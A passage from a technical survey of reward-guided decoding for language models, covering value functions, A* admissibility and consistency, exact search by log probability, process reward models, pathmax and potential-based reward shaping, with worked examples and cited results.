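When w = exp(r/T), the second line is the step-by-step sampling rule from the first section. When w = r and the reward is right-or-wrong, W is the average-completion value, and the decoder samples correct responses in proportion to their probabilities under the base model.

In C.1, with w = r, the first token is 0 with probability 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.125) = 1/3, and every sampled response that starts with 0 earns the full reward. One third of samples therefore earn the full reward at every length H. Ten samples include a best response 98% of the time, whereas beam search needs an exponential width to find one. In C.2, with w = exp(r/T) and H = 8, a sample earns the full reward 31% of the time, and the mean reward is 0.62, compared with 0.5 for beam search.

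Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that sampling is not always better at finding high rewards. If a single step decides between rewards of 1 and 0.9, greedy guidance always gets 1, while sampling with w = r gets 0.9 nearly half the time. The derivation also requires exact values, and errors in a learned value can build up over a long response.

Sampling step by step with these scores can be exponentially faster than sampling whole responses and rejecting the bad ones. Suppose a response takes 100 steps, and each step has two equally likely options, only one of which is right. The base model succeeds on average once in 2^100 attempts. The average score of the continuations is zero after any wrong option, so a decoder with exact averages avoids every wrong option and succeeds on its first attempt.

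### Should the value depend on the base model?

Rashid and colleagues object on principle to scoring a prefix by its average continuation. Guidance is supposed to improve on the base model, they argue, so a prefix should not lose value because the base model tends to continue it badly. On this view the value should depend only on the rewards, as the best-completion value does. Such a value would also stay valid if someone replaced the base model, whereas an average would need new rollouts.

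The objection is strongest where guidance can correct the base model's tendencies, as it can after A, and weaker where the decoder depends on the base model for its candidates. Suppose a perfect ending requires one step that the base model generates once in a million samples. The best-completion value counts that ending in full, but a decoder that samples six candidates per step will almost never reach it.

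Arguably, the best-completion value also contains too little information when rewards are only right or wrong. A model that can notice and correct its mistakes can recover from almost any prefix by writing that a step was wrong and starting again. The best-completion value is therefore 1 almost everywhere and cannot rank one step above another. The guarantee for greedy guidance still holds, because exact values would separate right from wrong near the length limit. Until then, the decoder can keep making mistakes and repeating itself without lowering its score, and the base model must propose the step that finally corrects the answer.

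In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make much the same argument about measuring steps by a very capable model's success rate. Such a model succeeds whether or not the previous step was useful, so its success rate barely changes from step to step. When they used such models' success rates as rewards in reinforcement learning, the trained models learned only to rephrase the question.

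They also tested intermediate cases, using the success rate of the best of K attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. The table applies this formula to two pairs of sibling steps, one on an easy problem and one on a hard problem.

| Attempts K | Easy problem: q = 0.3 and 0.6 | Gap | Hard problem: q = 0.02 and 0.10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
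| 1 (average) | 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.76 and 0.97 | 0.21 | 0.08 and 0.34 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.48 and 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited (best) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The order of two steps stays the same at every finite K, but a learned score cannot reliably separate them when the gap between them is smaller than its errors. Raising K somewhat widens the gap on hard problems, though raising it too far closes the gap on all problems. In beam search with a small Gemma model on MATH, Setlur and colleagues got better results with K = 4 than with K = 2 or K = 32. This supports the viability argument only indirectly, because their search ranked prefixes by the base model's average plus a multiple of the *change* in the best-of-K success rate, not by the best-of-K rate alone.

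Work on training labels confirms that models often recover from wrong steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* starts with hard (all-or-nothing) labels for each step, based on eight completions. It then stops counting completions that reach the right answer only by revising the step. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the labels' agreement with human judgments of step correctness from 0.52 to 0.69, measured by F1 (a score from 0 to 1). The paper treats positive labels that depended on such completions as false positives. They do misjudge whether the step is correct, but they are right as estimates of the best-completion value, since the prefix did lead to a correct answer. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) avoids all-or-nothing labels by dividing the success rate after a step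 by the success rate from the bare problem.

How widely the viability argument applies depends on the outcome reward. If only the final answer counts, a model can recover from almost any mistake. If every line of reasoning must also be valid, as in Cinquin and colleagues' definition, one false step can make a prefix permanently unviable, and the best-completion value then separates good steps from bad ones. With graded rewards, two prefixes can also differ in the best response they allow, even when both can lead to acceptable responses.

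## Admissibility: why an optimistic score lets search stop safely

Best-first search can return to a prefix it passed over earlier, so it can recover from a wrong choice that would ruin greedy guidance. But it is hard to know when to stop. After the search finds a good response, any unexpanded prefix might still lead to a better one, and the tree is far too large to check them all. An admissible score solves this problem because it is an upper bound on the reward that each prefix can lead to. If a finished response has a higher reward than the upper bound for every unexpanded prefix, the search can stop, because none of those prefixes can lead to a better response.

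### The theorem and its proof

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* proves the theorem for path costs. The version for rewards that arrive at the end of a response has three premises:

- the tree is finite, and expanding a prefix adds all its children to the frontier;
- s(p) ≥ best(p) for every unfinished prefix p;
- s(y) = r(y) for every finished response y.

The search always takes the highest-scored item from the frontier and stops the first time that item is a finished response. The theorem is that this response has the highest reward in the tree.

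To prove it, let y* be a best response and R its reward. Until the search stops, the frontier always contains y* or one of its prefixes. At the start, this is the root. Whenever the search expands a prefix of y*, it adds all the children, and one of them is the next prefix of y* (or y* itself). Call the item on the frontier p. If p is unfinished, y* is one of its completions, so s(p) ≥ best(p) = R. If p is y* itself, s(p) = R. Now suppose the search takes a finished response y. No item on the frontier scores higher than y, so

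r(y) = s(y) ≥ s(p) ≥ R.

No response has a reward above R, so r(y) = R. The search must stop eventually because the tree is finite.

The search can stop safely only when it removes a finished response from the frontier. When it first generates that response, another prefix on the frontier may still have an upper bound above the response's score.

In the small tree from the first section, A leads to rewards of 6 and −6, and B leads to 4. The table shows one run with admissible scores and one in which A's score is too low.

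| Round | A = 7, B = 5 | A = 3, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expands A. Frontier: 6, B (5), −6 | Expands B. Frontier: 4, A (3) |
| 2 | Takes the response worth 6 and stops | Takes the response worth 4 and stops |

The first run safely skips B because B's score of 5 rules out any reward above 5. In the second run, A's score of 3 wrongly rules out the reward of 6.

A pessimistic score doesn't always make the search miss the best response. If A scores 4.5, the search expands B first and finds the response worth 4, but it then expands A, because 4.5 is higher, and finds the response worth 6. Dinh, Russell and Su (2007), in *On the Value of Good Advice*, restate an older result that best-first search returns a response with the highest bottleneck, whether or not the scores are admissible. A response's bottleneck is the lowest score on its path, including its own final score but not the root's.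 B's response has a bottleneck of 4. The bottleneck of A's good ending is 6 if A scores 7, 4.5 if A scores 4.5, and 3 if A scores 3, so the search misses it only in the last case.

The rule also explains why prefix scores can safely be too high but not too low. If leaves are scored with their exact rewards, a response's bottleneck can never exceed its reward, so optimistic scores cannot make a poor response win. But a single underrated prefix can make the best response lose, however well the rest of its path scores.

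Admissible scores are useful even if the search runs out of time. Suppose the search has found the response worth 4 while A is still on the frontier with a score of 7. The best reward in the tree is at most 7, so stopping now loses at most 3 in reward.

### How decoding breaks the premises

The theorem assumes that the search generates every child of each node it expands. A token-by-token decoder can do this, but one that adds a whole line of reasoning at a time has to sample the children. If the sample misses the next prefix of y*, the frontier no longer contains any prefix of y*, and the proof fails.

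The theorem still holds for the smaller tree the decoder has sampled. A score admissible for the full tree is also admissible for the sampled one, since removing responses can only lower best(p). The guarantee then covers only responses built from sampled steps.

Some problems have exact leaf rewards, for example when a program can run tests or check a formal proof. If the reward is also right-or-wrong, the search can stop as soon as it generates a correct response, whatever the scores on the frontier, because no other response can score higher. The theorem adds little in that case. Without a checker, the theorem applies to the learned leaf score, and s(p) must be at least the highest learned score of any completion of p. If the leaf model badly overrates one response, an admissible search will find that response.

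The frontier also has to fit in memory. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a thousand expansions leave about 32 million prefixes on it. Practical decoders therefore limit its size and can discard the prefix that leads to the best response.

In *Recognition Performance of a Structured Language Model*, Chelba and Jelinek measured how often such failures occur in speech recognition. A fast first pass produced a set of possible transcriptions, and A* searched them for the one that a slower, better language model scored highest. To estimate the score of the remaining words, they added a fixed bonus per word to the first-pass scores, because the better model tends to assign higher probabilities. The estimate is admissible only if the bonus is large enough for every word. They also limited the frontier to 30 entries.

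For 585 of 2,427 test sentences, the search returned a transcription that scored lower than the best of 25 candidates set aside for comparison. In 310 of these cases, a prefix of the better candidate was still on the frontier when the search stopped, so the prefix's estimated score had been too low. In the other 275, the prefix had been dropped because of the limit on the frontier. The true number of failures may be higher, since the best of the 25 candidates was not always the best transcription.

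### Exact decoding by log probability

When the goal is to find the most probable response, zero is an admissible estimate of what the remaining tokens will add to the score, so f(p) = log π(p). Each further token multiplies the probability by at most 1, so log π(p) never rises as the text grows. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) call this property monotonicity in *Best-First Beam Search* and use it to speed up beam search, which can stop at the first finished response it takes and still return the same result.

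Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used the same bound in a depth-first search, which needs no frontier. They started with a translation from beam search and recorded its log probability, γ. The search then abandoned any prefix whose log probability fell below γ and raised γ whenever it found a more probable translation. When no branches remain, the best translation found is provably the most probable one. The search can be slow, but it needs little memory because it stores only the current path.

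They ran it on 2,169 sentences with an English–German translation model. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations (higher is better).

| Decoder | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences, and almost always for sentences longer than 40 tokens. A good translation of 30 tokens, each with probability 0.7, has a total probability of about 1 in 44,000. An empty translation requires only the decision to end immediately, so it is more probable even if the model gives that decision a probability of 1 in 10,000.

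Dividing the log probability by the length is a common remedy, but a prefix's score is then no longer an upper bound on the scores of its completions. For example, five tokens with an average log probability of −1 rise to an average of −0.85 when a sixth token adds −0.1. The search therefore can't discard a prefix just because its score is below γ, and Stahlberg and Byrne had to keep a separate bound for every possible length. On the 48% of sentences where they could complete this search, the translations were about the right length, but their BLEU score was 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

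Later work found that the problem depends on the task. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that inflect words. The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and greedy search often found the most probable one. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) found the problem in translation, where many outputs are acceptable, but not in grammar correction, where few are.

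In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) extended exact search to language models with 7 billion parameters. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts with the base version of LLaMA, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained to follow instructions. When base LLaMA's most probable response was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer.

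They also argue that a perfectly trained model can have the same fault. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. The model assigns probability (1 − ε)/2^100 to each good abstract and ε/10 to each bad output, so the bad outputs are more probable unless ε is below about 8 × 10^−30. If one example in a trillion is bad, exact search always returns a bad output, whereas sampling returns one about once in a trillion attempts.

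The theorem holds in all these experiments. Exact search returned the response with the highest leaf score, but the leaf score was a poor measure of quality. Chelba and Jelinek saw a milder version of this effect. In the 585 sentences where their search missed a higher-scoring transcription, the transcriptions it returned had fewer wrong words in total than the ones it missed.

### Which estimates are admissible

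An accurate score need not be admissible. If a score estimates best(p) with random errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, it falls below the true value half the time. If the errors are also independent and the path to the best response has ten prefixes, the chance that all ten scores are admissible is 1 in 1,024. The highest reward among several sampled completions is worse in this respect, because it can never exceed best(p) and so all its errors are pessimistic.

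With right-or-wrong rewards, an admissible score must give every viable prefix at least 1. A PRM that outputs probabilities below 1 therefore violates this condition at every viable prefix. This does no harm if a checker gives wrong responses a score of 0, because the search then continues past them. But if a learned model scores the finished responses, a wrong response with a score of 0.8 ends the search before it expands a viable prefix with a score of 0.7, even if a correct completion of that prefix would have scored 0.9.

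The opposite extreme is the trivial bound from the first section, which gives every unfinished prefix the maximum possible reward. Suppose a tree has two options at each of 100 steps, the maximum reward is 1, and the best response earns 0.9. Every unfinished prefix outranks that response, so the search must expand all of them, roughly 10^30, before it can stop.

A constant bound becomes useful if the base model's probability is part of the objective. If search maximizes log π(y) + w·r(y) and rewards are at most 1, then f(p) = log π(p) + w is admissible. With w = 5, once search finds a finished response with reward 0.8, it can discard every prefix with less than 37% of that response's probability.

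Gorman and Allauzen (2022), in *A\*, shortest string decoding for non-idempotent semirings*, provide the idea for a tighter bound. They search speech-recognition results in which several paths can spell the same text, and they prove that the total probability of all completions is an admissible estimate for the best one. This holds because a sum of non-negative numbers is never smaller than its largest term, whereas an average can be.

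For a language model, the probabilities of all completions of p add up to π(p), so the total just gives the zero estimate again. But the same argument also works if each completion has a weight of exp(w·r(y)). Taking logarithms of the weighted total gives

log π(p) + w·soft(p) ≥ log π(y) + w·r(y) for every completion y of p,

where soft(p) is the soft value from the previous section at temperature T = 1/w. The soft value is generally too low to be admissible when only reward counts, but it is admissible for this combined objective.

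In the small tree with w = 0.2, this bound scores A at −0.10 and B at 0.11. The search expands B, takes its ending at 0.11 and stops. With w·best(p) as the estimate, A started at 0.51, so the search had to expand it first. The search can skip A safely only if the soft values are exact, because an estimate from a few rollouts can miss the best completion and come out too low.

### Why nearly perfect scores can still be slow

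Admissibility guarantees that A* finds the best response, but not that it finds it quickly. In terms of reward, Dinh and colleagues state that A* must expand an unfinished prefix if its score and those of all the prefixes before it exceed R, the best reward in the tree. It never expands a prefix that scores below R, and whether it expands one that scores exactly R depends on how it breaks ties. How much work the search does therefore depends on how many prefixes score above the best response's actual reward.

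With exact best-completion values, no prefix scores above R. If the search prefers longer prefixes when scores are tied, it goes straight to a best response. But adding a positive constant c, however small, to the score of every unfinished prefix can make the search expand far more prefixes. Suppose a response has ten steps, with two equally good wordings for each step. All 1,024 responses earn R, and all 1,023 unfinished prefixes score R + c. The search must expand all of these prefixes before it can take a finished response, whereas with exact scores it expands only ten. With 100 steps, it expands about 10^30 prefixes with the added constant and 100 with exact scores.

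*How Good is Almost Perfect?* (Helmert and Röger, 2008) found the same effect in standard planning problems. Helmert and Röger counted the states that A* must expand when its heuristic is too optimistic by at most a small constant. In one problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With an error of one move, A* expands at least 125 states for 4 balls and about 5 million for 16 balls, which is half of all reachable states. With an error of three moves, it expands almost all of them. The balls can travel in many orders, so with an even number of balls about half of all reachable states lie on some optimal plan. Nearly all the others lie on plans two moves longer.

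Pohl showed earlier that the number of expansions grows only linearly with solution length when the heuristic's error is constant. Helmert and Röger point out that this result requires a single goal and only one route to each state. A tree of prefixes has only one route to each state, but decoding usually has more than one goal because many responses are acceptable. Helmert and Röger suggest treating equivalent states as one, which makes the robot problem easy because the balls are interchangeable. A decoder could similarly merge steps that differ only in wording, if it could recognise them reliably.

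Dinh and colleagues study trees with many solutions, which are closer to decoding, although they define the best solution as the shallowest one. Their heuristic is accurate to within a fraction ε of the true remaining distance. If it is also admissible, A* expands at most

2d^(εk) + k·N

nodes, where d is the number of children per node, k is the depth of the best solution and N is the number of solutions at depths below (1 + ε)k. With d = 2, k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first term is 2,048, compared with around 10^30 nodes for a search without a heuristic. The second term can still be enormous if there are many solutions of nearly the same length.

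If the heuristic can err in both directions, the first term becomes 2d^(2εk), or about 2.1 million in this example. N then counts solutions up to depth 120, and the search may return a solution 10% deeper than the best. Admissibility therefore improves the bound on running time as well as the guarantee on solution quality. These bounds assume that the heuristic's error shrinks as the search approaches a solution, but a PRM's error may not.

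### Two decoders modelled on A*

*NeuroLogic A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2021) uses the A* sum to generate text that must contain certain words. It ranks each candidate token by adding the log probability of the text so far to an estimate of how likely the missing words are to appear later, which it gets by letting the model continue for a few tokens. If the text has to mention snow, for example, the decoder may choose "winter" over the more probable "summer" because "snow" is more likely to follow it.

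Their estimate is not admissible, even in the simpler version without required words, where it is a weighted log probability of the continuation. Suppose the next token can be A, with probability 0.5, or B, with probability 0.4. After A, the most likely final token has probability 0.1, while after B the ending is certain. A greedy lookahead with a weight of 1 follows A and estimates log 0.05, or −3.0, although the best completion, through B, adds only log 0.4, or −0.9. An estimate of zero would be admissible but would give no information about the continuation.

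The method also discards candidates as beam search does, so the A* theorem would not apply even with an admissible estimate. Lu and colleagues do not claim that it does. The lookahead still helped in practice. On a task that requires writing a sentence containing several given words, human judges gave text from an unmodified GPT-2 model an overall rating of 2.70 out of 3 with lookahead and 2.50 without it.

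Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Q\**, stay closer to the original algorithm. Their best-first search expands the prefix with the highest

f(p) = g(p) + λ·h(p).

Here g(p) combines rewards for the steps so far, h(p) is a learned estimate of the value of the best completion, and λ is 1 in the experiments. Each expansion samples six next steps. The paper cites the theorem that A* finds the best path when its heuristic is admissible, but it does not show that its own heuristic is admissible, and there are good reasons to think it is not.

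The learned score can be too low, partly because of its training data. Wang and colleagues train on hard rollout labels, which are sometimes 0 for a viable prefix, so a model trained to minimise squared error learns a value below 1 for that prefix. The search then sets h(p) to the highest learned value among the sampled next steps, which may not include the best one. A neural network can also overestimate, but nothing in the training prevents it from underestimating.

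In the code-writing experiments, g(p) would break the condition even if h(p) were perfect. g(p) subtracts 0.5 when the program so far contains an error such as an unclosed bracket, and removes the penalty once later text fixes the error. A prefix that leads to a correct program can therefore have f(p) = −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, although the finished program will score 1.

The stopping rule also differs from A*'s. Wang and colleagues collect six finished responses for each question and return the one with the highest f. With admissible scores and exact leaf values, the first finished response would already be the best in the sampled tree, so the search could stop there.

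The search still outperformed best-of-N using the same learned value model. On GSM8K, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved 65.2% of problems without search, 74.5% with best-of-N and 78.8% with Q*. Adding a PRM for g(p) raised this to 80.8%. The gain over best-of-N was smaller with a stronger model on MATH, where accuracy rose from 54.3% to 55.4%. Some of the improvement may come from extra sampling, since the search draws six candidate steps at every expansion and the comparison does not control for the amount of generated text.

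## Consistency: three different conditions that share a name

The stopping theorem for A* requires only that the score be admissible, but descriptions of A* often list consistency as a requirement too. Planning and sampling each have their own version of consistency. All three versions compare a prefix with the prefixes one step longer, but a score can satisfy one and violate the others.

### Comparing a parent with its children

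Felner, Zahavi and colleagues (2011), in *Inconsistent heuristics in theory and practice*, define consistency for A* in terms of costs. A heuristic h is consistent if

h(x) ≤ c(x, y) + h(y)

whenever a path leads from x to y, where c(x, y) is the cost of the cheapest such path. It is enough to check neighbouring states. For rewards the inequality turns round, and if the only reward comes at the end of the response, it becomes

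s(p) ≥ s(pa) for every next step a.

Under *A\* consistency*, the score can stay level or fall as a response is extended, but never rise. If the score of every finished response also equals its exact reward, then the score s(p) of a prefix p is at least as high as the reward of every completion of p, so the score is admissible.

In optimal planning, the value of a prefix equals the highest value among its children. This is the max condition from the section on greedy guidance. When the leaves have exact rewards, only the best-completion value satisfies it.

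Rohatgi and colleagues use a third version, which they call Bellman consistency. The value of a prefix must equal the base model's average over its children:

V(p) = Σ π(a | p) · V(pa).

The name *average condition* will keep it apart from the other two.

The table shows four scores tested on a small tree. The base model chooses between E and F, and then between two endings, with equal probability each time. E's endings have rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, and F's have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4. All four scores equal the exact reward for finished responses.

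| | Loose bound | Uneven bound | Best-completion value | Average-completion value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Admissible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A* consistency | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Max condition | No | No | Yes | No |
| Average condition | No | No | No | Yes |

The uneven bound violates A* consistency because it rises from 0.90 at the root to 0.95 at E. It is still admissible, so A* finds the best response.

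A score that satisfies the max condition always satisfies A* consistency, since a parent equal to its highest child is at least as high as all its children. The average condition conflicts with both. A* consistency requires the parent to be at least as high as its highest child, but an average is lower than the highest value unless all the values are equal. A score can therefore satisfy the average condition and either of the others only if it is the same for every response the base model can write, and then it provides no guidance.

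The conflict disappears if the objective includes the base model's log probability, for the same reason that the soft value was admissible under that objective. If V is never negative and satisfies the average condition, π(p) · V(p) equals the sum of π(pa) · V(pa) over the children, so it never rises along a response. The average-completion value in the table violates A* consistency by itself, but its product with the prefix's probability falls from 0.55 at the root to 0.25 at E and 0.225 at E's better ending. A score trained for sampling can therefore guide A* too, if the goal is the response with the highest π(y) · V(y).

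### How the average condition stops errors from building up

Rohatgi and colleagues need the average condition for step-by-step sampling with a learned estimate V in place of the true average weight W. The sampler then writes the response y with probability

Π π(a | p) · V(pa) / Z(p), where Z(p) = Σ π(a | p) · V(pa),

and the product runs over the steps of y. Under the average condition, Z(p) equals V(p). Each intermediate value then appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, and everything cancels except π(y) · V(y)/V(root). Errors in the middle of the response have no effect.

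Suppose V is always within a factor κ of W. With the cancellation, the probability of every response is within a factor κ² of its correct value. Without it, each step can add another factor of κ², for a total of κ^(2H) over H steps. For κ = 1.01 and H = 100, these factors are 1.02 and 7.3.

Proposition G.4 in the same paper bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's distribution and the target, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of responses. Under the average condition, the distance is at most √(2 ln κ), plus a small error that more computation can reduce. Without the condition, the bound is H times as large. For κ = 1.01 and H = 100, the first bound is 0.14 and the second is 14, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 1. Rohatgi and colleagues also give examples in which errors do accumulate.

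A score that satisfies the average condition can still be wrong, because it may be the exact average for some other weighting of finished responses. There is no reason to expect a score trained by ordinary regression to satisfy the condition at all. One way to guarantee it is to train a second language model π̃ and define V(pa) = V(p) · π̃(a | p)/π(a | p). The base model's average of V(pa) is then V(p), because the second model's probabilities add up to 1. Sampling with this score is the same as sampling from the second model. Rohatgi and colleagues cite evidence that such implicit scores guide token-by-token decoding better than separately trained ones, and offer the proposition as an explanation.

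### What A* consistency prevents

In a graph, a consistent heuristic ensures that A* never expands the same node twice. Felner and colleagues give an example of what can happen without consistency. The start has an edge of weight 1 to b and an edge of weight 3 to c. The edge from b to c has weight 1, and the edge from c to the goal has weight 5. The heuristic is 6 at b and 1 at c, so it is admissible, but it drops by 5 across an edge of weight 1.

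Since f(c) = 3 + 1 = 4 and f(b) = 1 + 6 = 7, A* expands c first and finds a route of cost 8. It then expands b and finds a path to c of cost 2 instead of 3, so it has to expand c again to find the best route, of cost 7.

This can't happen with a consistent heuristic, because f never decreases along a route. If there were a better route to c, some node on that route would be on the frontier with a lower f than c, and A* would expand that node first.

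Martelli constructed a family of graphs in which repeated expansion doubles the work with each extra state, and the six-state graph needs 16 expansions. Felner and colleagues proved that this exponential growth requires solution costs to grow exponentially too. If A* expands N different states, the best solution costs λ, and every step cost is a whole-number multiple of Δ, then A* makes at most N + N·λ/Δ expansions in total. With steps of cost 1 and a best solution of 20 steps, that is an average of at most 21 expansions per state.

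None of this affects a tree of prefixes, where only one path leads to each node, so admissibility is enough there.

Consistency can matter again if a decoder merges equivalent prefixes, such as two differently worded derivations of the same equation, but only if the two routes can have different values of g. With an outcome reward alone, g is zero for both, so a second route to the merged node is never better than the first. If the objective includes log probability, the search may find the more probable wording second, and it must then update every prefix below the merged node. A constant bound on the reward still prevents these updates because log probability never rises along a response, but a learned score generally does not prevent them.

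### Pathmax and the lowest step score

Pathmax, a repair that Mérő introduced in 1984, carries the parent's bound down to the child. If the parent has a higher f than the child in a minimum-cost problem, the child takes the parent's value. For rewards, the repaired score t is

t(root) = s(root), and t(pa) = min(t(p), s(pa)).

This is valid because every completion of the child is also a completion of the parent, so an upper bound for the parent also holds for the child. In the table, pathmax lowers the uneven bound at E from 0.95 to 0.90, and the score then satisfies A* consistency.

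The pathmax repair always works in a tree but may not work in a graph. *Common Misconceptions Concerning Heuristic Search* (Holte, 2010) shows this with a counterexample. One route to node B goes through A and costs 2, and another goes through C and costs 18. The heuristic is 99 at A, 11 at C and 0 at B, and the step to C costs 9. A* expands C at f = 20, and B inherits that value, while A stays on the frontier at f = 100. The search therefore expands B through C first and has to expand it again after it reaches A. Pathmax doesn't prevent this because it carries bounds only along routes that the search has already taken.

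Mérő also had a rule for passing bounds up from children to their parent. For rewards, if every child scores below the parent, the parent's score can be lowered to that of the highest-scoring child. Applying this from the leaves up through a whole tree with exact leaf rewards turns any admissible score into the best-completion value. But the rule requires the scores of all the children, so a decoder that samples its candidates cannot rely on it.

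Unrolling the pathmax formula gives the lowest score on the path so far:

t(p) = min of s over the root and all prefixes up to p.

This has the same form as taking the lowest step score, a common way to rate a solution with a PRM. The justification for pathmax does not carry over, however. The lower of two upper bounds is a tighter upper bound, but PRM scores are not upper bounds on anything. If the PRM mistakenly gives one good step a score of 0.1, no later prefix can score above 0.1, however good the rest of the response is.

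Best-first search on the minimum step score is guaranteed to find the response in its search tree whose lowest step score is highest. Adding steps can never raise the minimum, so the value of an unfinished prefix is an upper bound on the value of all its completions, and the stopping theorem applies.

The bottleneck result that Dinh and colleagues restate implies that best-first search finds such a response even if it ranks prefixes by their latest score alone. Taking the running minimum changes only how that search breaks ties. It matters in beam search, which permanently discards prefixes and so can lose one whose early steps scored well but whose latest step did not.

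### Multiplying step scores

The other common rule is to multiply the step scores. If q₁, …, qₙ are probabilities, then

F(p) = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ

can only stay level or fall as the response grows. Best-first search on F therefore finds the response with the highest product in the tree. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary route-planning problem in which each step costs −log q and the heuristic is zero.

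If each qᵢ is the probability that step i is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, the product is the probability that the whole solution contains no error. Best-first search then finds the solution that the PRM rates most likely to be free of errors. This may not be the solution most likely to have the right final answer, since a later step can correct an earlier mistake.

The minimum and the product of step scores can rank two solutions differently. A solution with five steps scored 0.9 each has a minimum of 0.9 and a product of 0.59. A solution with three steps scored 0.8, 1 and 1 has a minimum and product of 0.8. The first solution ranks higher by minimum but lower by product.

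The product also favours short prefixes. Two steps scoring 0.9 each have a product of 0.81, which ranks above ten steps scoring 0.97 each, with a product of 0.74. The search therefore keeps returning to prefixes near the root, because a heuristic of zero doesn't account for the steps they still need. A tighter bound would help. If no step can score above 0.98 and a prefix needs at least eight more steps, multiplying its product by 0.98^8, or about 0.85, keeps the estimate admissible.

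Averaging the step scores provides no such guarantee, because an average can rise, just as the log probability divided by length can.

*Cost-Algebraic Heuristic Search*, by Edelkamp, Jabbar and Lluch Lafuente, generalised A* to many ways of combining step costs, including measures of network quality. Holte and Zilles explain in *On the Optimal Efficiency of Cost-Algebraic A\** that an admissible heuristic still guarantees the best path in this wider setting. The results about A* expanding the fewest possible states only partly carry over.

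### Step rewards that cancel

A* consistency can also be written as a condition on the steps. Give each step from x to y the new cost

c′(x, y) = c(x, y) + h(y) − h(x).

The heuristic is consistent exactly when no new cost is negative. Along a path from the start to n, every intermediate h appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the new costs add up to

g(n) + h(n) − h(start) = f(n) − h(start).

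Ranking nodes by f is therefore the same as ranking them by their new cost so far, so A* with a consistent heuristic is equivalent to a search with no heuristic on a graph with different edge costs. Since h is zero at the goal, the cost of every complete route changes by the same amount, −h(start), so the best route stays the same.

Reinforcement learning uses the same transformation under the name *potential-based reward shaping*. The aim is to help a learner that would otherwise get a reward only at the end. Extra rewards can easily change what the learner should do. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that the best behaviour does not change if the extra reward has the form

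γΦ(x′) − Φ(x),

where Φ, the potential, is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. *Reward Shaping* (2025), a set of lecture notes, traces a similar result to Porteus in 1975. The notes also prove that shaping preserves near-optimality: a policy that falls short of the best by some amount falls short by the same amount afterwards.

For decoding, we can set γ = 1 and use the score of an unfinished prefix as its potential. If the potential of a finished response is zero, the shaped rewards along the whole response add up to r(y) − s(root). Since s(root) is the same for every response, the intermediate scores don't change how the responses rank. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) explicitly requires the final potential to be zero. If a decoder uses s(y) as the final potential instead, the total becomes r(y) + s(y) − s(root), and the learned score affects which response ranks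 highest.

The cancellation also means that step rewards defined as changes in one score rank unfinished prefixes the same way the score itself does. The rewards up to a prefix p sum to s(p) − s(root), and s(root) is the same for every prefix. PRM scores don't cancel when they are added up. Ten steps with scores of 0.8 sum to 8 and five sum to 4, so the decoder can raise its total by padding the solution with extra steps.

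Shaping preserves the best response but doesn't make it easy to find. Greedy guidance by the next step's shaped reward still picks the child with the highest s, so it works only if s ranks the children correctly. When the potential is the best-completion value, every step on the best path has a shaped reward of zero, and every step that rules out the best reward has a negative shaped reward. In the small tree, the step to E gets 0 and the step to F gets −0.1.

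With an average as the potential, good steps earn positive rewards instead. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential that rises along an error-free proof, collapses at the first error and does not change afterwards. The paper presents this as a model of what a step reward should look like and claims no formal guarantee, because the true value is unavailable. *TACO* (2026), which trains language model agents to use tools, makes a similarly limited claim. Its step reward is the change in the correctness of test answers between two points in the agent's reasoning. This has the form of a potential difference, but the training method rescales rewards across groups of responses, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

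### A*-Decoding

Chatziveroglou (2025), in *A\*-Decoding*, applies the A* formula to a language model guided by a PRM. Let s(p) be the PRM's score for a prefix, between 0 and 1. The heuristic is h(p) = 1 − s(p), and the cost of a step from p to pa is

max(0, h(p) − h(pa)) = max(0, s(pa) − s(p)).

The cost of a step is therefore the amount by which it raises the PRM score, or zero if it lowers the score. The search expands the prefix with the lowest f = g + h. Chatziveroglou interprets the cost as progress, like distance covered on a map.

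He notes that this cost makes the heuristic consistent, which is true regardless of the PRM's quality. Consistency requires the cost of a step to be at least h(p) − h(pa), and the definition sets the cost to that amount or zero, whichever is larger, so the inequality would hold even if the PRM gave every prefix a random score.

The definitions also determine what f measures. Let U be the total of all rises in the PRM score along the path to p, and D the total of all falls. Then g(p) = U, and s(p) = s(root) + U − D. Hence

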